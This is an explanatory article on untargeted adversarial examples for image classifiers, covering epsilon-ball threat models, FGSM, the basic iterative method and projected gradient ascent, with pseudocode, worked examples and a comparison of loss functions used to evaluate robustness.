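# Untargeted adversarial examples: gradient ascent within an epsilon ball, and the case for min-max adversarial training

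## What an untargeted adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, using a change too slight to affect the right answer. In the standard case, an attacker slightly shifts the pixel values of a photograph in a pattern computed from the model itself. A network that recognised the object in the original now names a different one, while a person sees the same picture. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognition, text and malware detection. An adversarial example is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

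*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In one place, the main text describes evasion (the general name for attacks on a finished model's inputs) more narrowly, as moving an input into a class of the attacker's choice. The glossary definition is the better guide here because it covers the untargeted case, which the narrower description leaves out.

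### Scores, losses and two gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers, and returns one of $k$ labels. A neural network does this by computing a score $z_j$ for every class and returning the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the true label $y$ received:

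$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A probability of 0.99 on the true class gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

Cross-entropy loss is closely related to error, but it doesn't always determine whether the model errs. With ten classes, a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct answer, because the true class then holds more than half the probability. A loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong one. In between, the answer depends on how the rest of the probability is spread over the other classes. An attack that increases the cross-entropy therefore uses it as a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for whether the model errs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, instead use the margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score and is positive exactly when the model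 errs.

Backpropagation, the routine that computes derivatives layer by layer, can differentiate the loss with respect to the weights or with respect to the input. Training needs the first of these, $\nabla_\theta L$. It holds the image fixed and gives the change in loss as each weight moves. An attack needs $\nabla_x L$, which holds the weights fixed and gives the change in loss as each pixel value moves. A linear model shows the difference well. Let its scores be $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, and let $e_j$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Then

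$$\nabla_{w_j} L = (p_j - e_j)\,x, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_j (p_j - e_j)\,w_j$$

The gradient with respect to the weights is a multiple of the image, while the gradient with respect to the input is a combination of the weight vectors. The input gradient points away from the true class's weights and towards those of the wrong classes, and the wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities contribute most. An attacker who steps along it changes the image without changing the model.

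### The epsilon ball

Without a limit on the change the problem is empty, since an attacker could simply swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a lorry. The usual limit is a ball around the input. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the attacked input is $x + \delta$, and fix a budget $\varepsilon$. Two ways of measuring size, or norms, account for most of the work on images:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

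The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so all of them can change by the full amount at once, and the "ball" is a cube. The ℓ2 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest nearly untouched. Under either norm, $x + \delta$ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A common budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$ in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better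 than guessing.

A value of $\varepsilon$ means little without its norm, because the two norms give very different numbers for the same perturbation. At a corner of the 8/255 cube, every value has moved by the full amount, and the ℓ2 distance from the centre is $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 could instead move three of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ limit rules out.

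The definition assumes that changes inside the ball don't alter the true class, an assumption Carlini and colleagues state explicitly. At an epsilon of 8/255, this is easy to accept for most photographs. The later section on people and deployed systems covers whether the ball resembles the limits on a real attacker.

### Any wrong answer, or one chosen in advance

An untargeted attack on an input $x$ with true label $y$ succeeds if it finds a $\delta$ in the ball with

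$$f(x + \delta) \neq y$$

A targeted attack fixes a wrong class $t$ beforehand and succeeds only if $f(x + \delta) = t$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines targeted and untargeted attacks in this form, and the NIST taxonomy makes the same distinction in words. In older security literature, "targeted" may instead mean that the attacker is after particular samples or a particular user, so Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific".

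Since a classifier always returns exactly one label, a wrong answer must be some particular wrong answer, and the untargeted success set is the union of the targeted ones:

$$\{\delta : f(x+\delta) \neq y\} = \bigcup_{t \neq y} \{\delta : f(x+\delta) = t\}$$

*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack that accepts any incorrect label as its target. For an image in CIFAR-10, there are nine incorrect labels. Any successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one, and the smallest perturbation that causes any error is the smallest of the nine minimum perturbations, one for each incorrect label.

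Untargeted attacks are therefore easier in theory. Carlini and colleagues agree, but add that in practice trying each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than running a single untargeted search. This can happen because the union describes which perturbations exist, while a search follows a surrogate loss and can miss them. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the true class, whereas targeted attacks raise its confidence in another class, so the searches can arrive at different perturbations.

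An untargeted attack can also succeed trivially. Suppose a classifier has separate labels for Norfolk and Norwich terriers, two breeds that many people can't tell apart, and gives a photograph a score of 5.1 for the first and 5.0 for the second. A tiny perturbation in the right direction reverses their order. Under the definition, this is as much a success as making the model classify the dog as a lorry. If the model already had the breed wrong, $\delta = 0$ succeeds, although some authors exclude such inputs by requiring that the model classify the original correctly. A high untargeted success rate on a dataset with many very similar classes is therefore a poor measure of how harmful the errors would be.

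Untargeted adversarial examples are the right notion for worst-case error. A model is robust on an input only if nothing in the ball makes it err, so any error disproves robustness. With ten classes, a failed attack towards "lorry" leaves eight other wrong answers untested. Random testing can also miss rare errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary searches for it deliberately. A targeted attack is the natural test when only one error matters, as when a malware detector passes a malicious file as harmless. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

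### The attacker's knowledge and powers

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wants any misclassification. The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which Vassilev and colleagues define broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A gradient attack requires less, because the architecture and weights are enough to compute $\nabla_x L$. The attacker may change the test input (NIST calls this "testing data control"), but only within the ball, and may not change the weights, training data or code.

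Few real attackers have the model's weights, but the threat model includes access to them because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against one who can only query it, but that the reverse does not hold. They are also unwilling to limit the attacker's computation, since it is hard to think of an attacker who can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

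Given a norm and a budget, robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which $f(x + \delta) = y$ for every $\delta$ in the ball. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the ball includes $\delta = 0$. Computing it exactly is possible in principle, but it would require determining the classifier's output at every point of a 3,072-dimensional region for each image, so researchers run attacks instead.

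An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack on 100 test images finds a working perturbation for 40 of them, robust accuracy on those 100 images is somewhere between zero and 60%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other 60. If the evaluator counts an image as misclassified when either of two attacks succeeds, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, adding the second attack can lower the upper bound but never raise it. A lower bound requires a proof that covers the whole ball.

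Biggio and Roli describe white-box attacks as giving an empirical upper bound on the damage to a classifier. This is fair as a comparison with attackers who know less, but someone with the same knowledge and a better search could do more damage, so a white-box attack may not find the true worst case.

### Two papers from 2013 and two different questions

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear spam filter. Two groups independently introduced gradient-based attacks in 2013.

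One group came from computer security. In a conference paper of 2013 that they posted online again four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered a detector with two classes, legitimate and malicious, and a continuous score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious files. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and solves

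$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The procedure repeatedly takes a short step down the gradient of $g$, projects the result back to the edge of the permitted region if it falls outside, and stops once the improvement becomes negligible. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the subject of the next section, has the same outline. The procedure was tested on handwritten digits and on a detector of malicious PDF files, and the detector proved easy to evade.

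Biggio and colleagues pushed $g$ as low as possible, even though crossing zero would have counted as evasion, because a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses by moving the threshold slightly. They also found that the descent, like all such searches, can settle in a flat region far from any training data, where $g$ is still positive and the attack has failed. To counter this, they added a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate files, but this leads to more changes to the file.

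The other group was trying to understand what networks learn. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change $r$ that gives an image a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_r\; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i$$

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy et al. had expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The exact problem is hard, so Szegedy et al. used L-BFGS (an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the perturbation $r$ and the loss for label $l$. They searched for a weighting that gave a solution the network labelled $l$. This is formally a targeted attack, and in their best-known figure the network labels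 every altered photograph an ostrich. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) explains that the method can be made untargeted by replacing $l$ with the true label and reversing the sign of the cross-entropy, so that the optimiser increases the loss.

The paper also compares adversarial changes with random noise. For a small network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify the entire training set. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5%. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. This also explains how a network can look stable under ordinary testing even though nearly every input has a misclassified one close to it.

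The two papers gave the field two ways to pose the problem. One is to find the smallest change that fools the model, and the other is to find the change within a fixed budget that produces the highest loss (or the lowest detector score). Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. They argue that minimal changes reveal how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker who could make larger changes would do so to make the model as confident as possible in its error.

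The disagreement matters little for robust accuracy alone. Let $r^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes any error on $x$. An adversarial example exists within the ball exactly when $r^*(x) \le \varepsilon$, so solving either problem perfectly would give the same robust accuracy at that $\varepsilon$. Solving the smallest-change version also gives the robust accuracy for every other budget. But the average of $r^*(x)$ can rank models differently from robust accuracy. Suppose that model A has $r^*(x) = 0.03$ on every input, while model B has $r^*(x) = 0.01$ on half of them and $0.07$ on the other half. B has the larger average, 0.04 compared with 0.03, but at a budget of 0.02 B fails on half the inputs and A on none.

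The fixed-budget version avoids that trap, because it states the budget first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and call it the inner maximisation. The weights stay fixed and only $\delta$ moves. The loss of a neural network is not a concave function of its input, so a climb towards this maximum may end on a lower peak, and how good an attack is depends on how it climbs.

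## How projected gradient ascent finds one

Backpropagation gives an attacker the gradient of the loss only at a single point. Projected gradient ascent therefore treats the loss as linear over a short distance, takes the step that would increase the loss most if that were true, and computes the gradient again at the new point. If a step ends outside the ball, the attack moves the perturbation to the nearest point in the ball before continuing.

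### The best small step

Let $\delta$ be the current perturbation and let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ be the input gradient at that point. For a small further change $v$,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta + v, y) \approx L(\theta, x + \delta, y) + g \cdot v$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, so the best step is the $v$ that maximises $g \cdot v$ among all changes of size at most $\alpha$, the step size. This step depends on the norm used to measure size.

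Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can change by up to $\alpha$ whatever the others do. The product $g_i v_i$ is then largest when $v_i$ is $\alpha$ with the same sign as $g_i$, so

$$v = \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot v = \alpha \sum_i |g_i|$$

Under the ℓ2 norm, the coordinates share one budget. Among all vectors of a given length, the one with the largest product with $g$ points in the same direction as $g$, so

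$$v = \alpha \,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g \cdot v = \alpha \|g\|_2$$

With $g = (1, 1.5)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the ℓ∞ step is $(1, 1)$ and the linear formula gives a gain of 2.5. The ℓ2 step is $(0.55, 0.83)$ and the gain is 1.80. Taking the sign moves steep and shallow coordinates by the same amount, which is right for ℓ∞ because it limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

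*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) derives both steps in this way and adds the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes. Under this norm, the best step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. Changing one pixel value at a time is slow, so the paper's attack spreads each step over several coordinates.

A plain gradient step would add $\alpha g$. Maini and colleagues avoid it because the gradient at an unmodified image is typically too small for efficient progress, whereas the sign step and the normalised step have a fixed size for any nonzero $g$. Mądry and colleagues give a similar practical reason, that a fixed size makes $\alpha$ easier to choose. However, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, write PGD with the raw gradient,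 so "PGD" may refer to different steps in different papers.

The ℓ∞ gain is a sum over every pixel value, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument for a linear score $w \cdot x$. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ size stays at $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and weights of magnitude 0.05, the score rises by 4.8. If the attacker picks each sign by coin toss, the expected change is zero and its standard deviation is only 0.087, 55 times smaller than the adversarial change. Random noise of the same size therefore does far less damage, as Szegedy and colleagues had found on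 handwritten digits.

### Returning to the allowed region

Projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it, measured by Euclidean distance. For the two norms this gives

$$\text{ℓ∞:}\quad \delta_i \leftarrow \min\{\varepsilon, \max\{-\varepsilon, \delta_i\}\} \qquad\qquad \text{ℓ2:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{\max\{\varepsilon, \|\delta\|_2\}}$$

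The ℓ∞ projection clips each coordinate separately, and the ℓ2 projection shortens the whole vector without changing its direction. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = (0.15, 0.05)$, clipping gives $(0.10, 0.05)$, which changes the direction, and rescaling gives $(0.095, 0.032)$. Neither projection changes a perturbation that is already inside its ball.

The attacked image must also have valid pixel values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine the two limits into one formula for the ℓ∞ case. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an original value $X_i$ and a proposed value $X'_i$, it reads

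$$X'_i \leftarrow \min\{255,\; X_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X_i - \varepsilon,\; X'_i\}\}$$

If a pixel's original value is 250 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, its new value must lie between 242 and 255. The $\varepsilon$ limit and the valid pixel range each restrict every coordinate to an interval, so clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest point that satisfies both.

Under the ℓ2 norm, rescaling and then clipping still satisfies both limits, because clipping to valid pixel values can only shorten the perturbation. But it may leave some of the budget unused. Suppose two pixels have values $(0, 0.5)$, the budget is 0.25 and the proposed perturbation is $(-0.3, 0.4)$. Rescaling gives $(-0.15, 0.2)$. The first pixel can't go below zero, so clipping leaves $(0, 0.2)$, although $(0, 0.25)$ was also allowed.

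Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that clipping between steps causes a problem for optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the point without updating the momentum. Simple PGD doesn't use momentum, so this objection doesn't apply to it. One of Carlini and Wagner's alternatives to clipping writes each attacked pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimises $w_i$ instead, so that every value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel.

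Image files also store pixel values as integer levels. Carlini and Wagner round their results to the nearest level and count an attack as successful only if it survives the rounding. Rounding matters for their attacks because they look for very small changes, but they note that it rarely affects a one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. When an ℓ∞ budget is a whole number of levels, such as 8 out of 255, rounding can't push the image out of the ball, but it can undo an attack that only just succeeded.

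### Why an ascent is called descent

Textbooks on optimisation usually state problems as minimisations, and the standard method for a minimisation with constraints is projected gradient descent. An untargeted attack maximises the loss $L$, which is the same as minimising $-L$. A descent step on $-L$ subtracts the gradient of $-L$, and two minus signs make a plus:

$$\delta - \alpha \nabla(-L) = \delta + \alpha \nabla L$$

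Mądry and colleagues describe their attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". It is now usually called just projected gradient descent.

A targeted attack uses gradient descent because it lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives one-step versions of both attacks. The untargeted attack adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$ for the true label $y$, and the targeted one subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$ for the chosen label $t$. A program that confuses adding with subtracting will make the image easier to classify, so an attack that increases a model's accuracy probably contains this mistake.

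### FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues took the largest possible step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear over the whole ball and goes straight to the best corner:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This takes one run of backpropagation per image. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it is also exact, because the loss is an increasing function of a linear score. The gradient therefore has the same signs everywhere in the ball, and no other allowed perturbation raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

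The method has no such guarantee on deep networks, but it still worked. At the same $\varepsilon$, a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In one of the paper's examples, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks behave in a largely linear way. The results are good evidence that following the linear approximation often leads to an error, but a step can cause an error without coming near the highest loss in the ball.

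Experiments on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the waste. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM gave an error rate of about 63 to 69% for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Each larger ball contains all the smaller ones, so a perfect attacker with $\varepsilon = 32$ could use any perturbation allowed at $\varepsilon = 2$, and many others. FGSM can't, because it always moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$.

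Kurakin and colleagues repeated the sign step with a smaller step size. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, changes each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, clips the result to the ball, and computes a new gradient. They ran it for $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\, 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, enough to reach the edge of the ball with a moderate amount of computation. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a pretrained network, it produced better adversarial images than FGSM for $\varepsilon$ below 48. They note that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

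PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, has the same update but starts from a random point in the ball. An earlier one-step attack, RAND-FGSM, also began with a random move. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes it as a response to models on which the gradient at the original image misleads the attacker. Many authors ignore the difference in starting point. Maini and colleagues, for example, treat the basic iterative method as ℓ∞ PGD.

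The three attacks are settings of one procedure, shown here for the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1:

```
Input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, steps T, restarts R

repeat R times:
    δ ← 0, or a random point in the ball
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    for t = 0, 1, ..., T:
        if f(x + δ) ≠ y: return δ
        if t < T:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
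            δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
            δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return "no adversarial example found"
```

FGSM starts at zero with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ and $T = 1$. The basic iterative method also starts at zero but takes more, smaller steps. PGD starts at a random point, so it is useful to set $R$ above 1. For an ℓ2 attack, the normalised gradient replaces the sign, and rescaling replaces the clip to $\pm\varepsilon$.

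### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the loss, as a function of the perturbation, is

$$L(\delta) = \delta_1 + 1.5\,\delta_2 - 2\,\delta_2^2$$

with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 and a start at zero. Ignore the limits on pixel values. The gradient is $(1,\; 1.5 - 4\delta_2)$. Its first coordinate is always positive, so the loss keeps rising with $\delta_1$. The second coordinate changes sign at $\delta_2 = 0.375$, where the loss is highest in that direction.

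At the start, the gradient is $(1, 1.5)$. Both components are positive, so FGSM jumps to $(1, 1)$. The linear approximation gives a loss of 2.5 there, but the true value is $1 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.5$ because the step goes far past the peak in $\delta_2$.

PGD with a step size of 0.25 follows the same gradient to begin with but checks it again after each step:

| Step | $\delta$ | Loss | Signs of the gradient there |
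|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | +, + |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | +, − |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.0 | +, + |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | +, − |
| 5 | (1, 0.25) | 1.25 | +, + |
| 6 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | +, − |

Projection first has an effect at step 5, where the update gives $\delta_1 = 1.25$ and clipping reduces it to 1. From then on, the attack alternates forever between $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0.25)$, both of which have a loss of 1.25. The true maximum is $1 + 0.5625 - 0.28125 \approx 1.281$, at $(1, 0.375)$, halfway between those two points.

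PGD therefore does far better than FGSM here but still misses the maximum. Whether this matters depends on the loss at which the model starts to err. If it errs wherever the loss is above 1.2, PGD has found an adversarial example and FGSM hasn't. If it errs only where the loss is above 1.27, adversarial examples exist near $(1, 0.375)$, but this run will never reach one, however many steps it takes.

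*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same kind of alternation on the edge of a ball and uses it to save computation on real networks. When the step size is fixed and each step depends only on the current point, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps, so the paper's method stops the run there.

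A smaller step narrows the gap in this example. With a step size of $\alpha$, the run ends up within $\alpha$ of the best $\delta_2$, and the loss falls short by at most $2\alpha^2$. With a step size of 0.1, the loss alternates between 1.27 and 1.28. Repeating the FGSM-sized step, $\alpha = 1$, doesn't help because the attack alternates between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the loss never goes above 1.

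Tsiligkaridis and Roberts study the Frank–Wolfe method. It finds the corner of the ball that maximises the linearised loss, as FGSM does, but then moves only part of the way there. Each new point is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so it stays inside the ball and needs no projection. In the example, a standard schedule of shrinking steps moves it 1, 2/3, 1/2 and then 2/5 of the way, to $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1/3)$, $(1, 1/3)$ and $(1, 0.6)$. The loss is 1.278 at the third point, better than the 1.25 that PGD reached with a step size of 0.25, but falls to 1.18 at the fourth. An attack can pass a better point than the one where it finishes, so it is worth keeping the best perturbation from the whole run.

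### Step size, steps and restarts

The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, an attack that starts at zero perturbation never reaches the edge of the ball. The table gives the settings of several attacks. Its last column is the step size times the number of steps, divided by $\varepsilon$, which is the farthest any pixel value can travel as a multiple of $\varepsilon$.

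| Attack | ε | Step size | Steps | Farthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 1 | 1 ε |
| Basic iterative method, at ε = 8/255 | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25 ε |
| PGD, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 ε |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, in training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 ε |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 ε |
| PGD, 100-step tests | ε | 2.5ε/100 | 100 | 2.5 ε |

The four PGD rows are from Mądry and colleagues, who used the last one to test their models at many values of $\varepsilon$ and under the ℓ2 norm. For $T$ steps, its step size is $\alpha = 2.5\varepsilon / T$. Mądry and colleagues explain that the factor of 2.5 should let the attack reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. The steps total $2.5\varepsilon$ and the ball is $2\varepsilon$ wide, so an attack that crosses the ball has $0.5\varepsilon$ of movement left.

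Their own training settings don't meet this rule. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 levels cover 14 levels, but a pixel that starts at one side of the ball needs 16 to reach the other. If the sign of its gradient never changes, about one coordinate in eight ends short of the edge. The shortfall is at most 2 levels, so it probably weakens the attack only slightly. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover only $1.33\varepsilon$, but most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A black pixel can only become lighter, so its allowed range is $\varepsilon$ wide rather than $2\varepsilon$, and the 40 steps are enough to cross it.

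Restarts address a different problem, which is that a climb can end on the wrong peak. Consider a single pixel with $\varepsilon = 1$ and

$$L(\delta) = \delta^2 - 0.2\,\delta + 0.5\,\delta^3$$

The slope at zero is $-0.2$, so an attack that starts there and takes small steps moves left and finishes at $\delta = -1$ with a loss of 0.7. The highest loss is 1.3, at $\delta = 1$, but only runs that start to the right of about 0.09 reach it. A uniformly random start reaches it 45% of the time, and at least one of five random starts reaches it 95% of the time. Repeating the attack from zero would give 0.7 every time because the procedure is deterministic.

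Mądry and colleagues measured both remedies on an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD. With 40 steps and a single start, the network's accuracy under attack was 93.2%. Using 100 steps lowered this to 91.8%, and using 20 random starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%. Doing both lowered it to 89.3%. The restarts found more errors than the extra steps but took more computation, since 20 runs of 40 steps need up to 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for the single longer run. Evaluating the network with only the first attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 3.9 percentage points.

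### When to stop

Measuring robust accuracy requires only one error per image, so the procedure above stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. Checking for an error adds almost no computation, because computing the gradient already requires the model's scores. Doldo and colleagues found that an undefended ImageNet network gave a wrong answer after a median of three steps, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. Starting from zero perturbation, three such steps change each pixel by at most $3\varepsilon/4$. According to the same paper, three widely used attack libraries ran every step without checking for an error.

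Descriptions of the older attacks also differ on when to stop. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) has the basic iterative method stop at the first misclassified image, whereas Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps in advance. When measuring accuracy, a fixed number of steps wastes computation after the first misclassification. An evaluator who checks only the final image can also miss a successful attack, since a later step can produce an image that is classified correctly again.

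The first adversarial example on the path may lie just across the decision boundary, where the model is barely more confident in the wrong class than in the right one. An attacker who wants a confident mistake, or anyone trying to solve the inner maximisation, should continue past this point, because the aim is the highest loss rather than any error.

### Which loss to climb

So far the attack has maximised whatever loss it received, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. But the highest cross-entropy in the ball need not be at a misclassified point. Suppose a model with three classes gives these probabilities at two allowed perturbations, with the true class listed first:

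| Perturbation | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.916 | correct |
| B | 0.45, 0.54, 0.01 | 0.799 | wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which is lower at A. The model's answer is wrong when another class has a higher probability than the true class, which happens only at B. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose A over B. If A had the highest loss in the ball and the evaluator tested only A, they would record the image as robust even though B is an adversarial example. Checking the model's answer at every step catches B if the attack's path passes through it, but it may not.

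The margin loss, the quantity that Biggio and Roli use, removes the mismatch:

$$m(\delta) = \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x + \delta) - z_y(x + \delta)$$

Ignoring ties, $m$ is positive exactly when the model errs, so finding its maximum over the ball would show whether the ball contains an adversarial example. Differences between scores equal differences between log-probabilities, so the margin is $\log(0.30/0.40) = -0.29$ at A and $\log(0.54/0.45) = 0.18$ at B, which now correctly ranks B above A.

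Carlini and Wagner made this loss standard in attacks on neural networks. They stated it for a target class $t$ and minimised $\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t$, which is negative when the model predicts $t$. Replacing $t$ with the true label and reversing the sign gives the untargeted form.

The two losses are closely related. Dividing out the true class's score in the softmax formula gives

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\,z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

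With two classes, the sum has one term and $L = \log(1 + e^{m})$. Cross-entropy then increases with the margin, so the sign steps are the same for both losses. With more classes, cross-entropy combines all the rivals, so several weak ones can outweigh one strong enough to win, as happens at A. An attack on the margin depends only on the leading rival at each step, and it may switch direction when another takes the lead. Attacking each wrong class in turn avoids the switching but multiplies the computation by the number of wrong classes.

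Another reason Carlini and Wagner preferred scores to probabilities is that when a model is very confident in the true class, the probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image and the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) introduces a new loss for this reason. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) likewise recommends objectives built on scores, on the grounds that scores vary mostly linearly while the loss can vary exponentially.

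Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST examples, combining each objective with several ways of keeping pixels valid. With random target classes and projected descent, attacks using cross-entropy and the score margin both succeeded every time, but the average ℓ2 perturbation was 4.11 for cross-entropy and 3.41 for the margin. Attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities instead of scores succeeded only 74% of the time.

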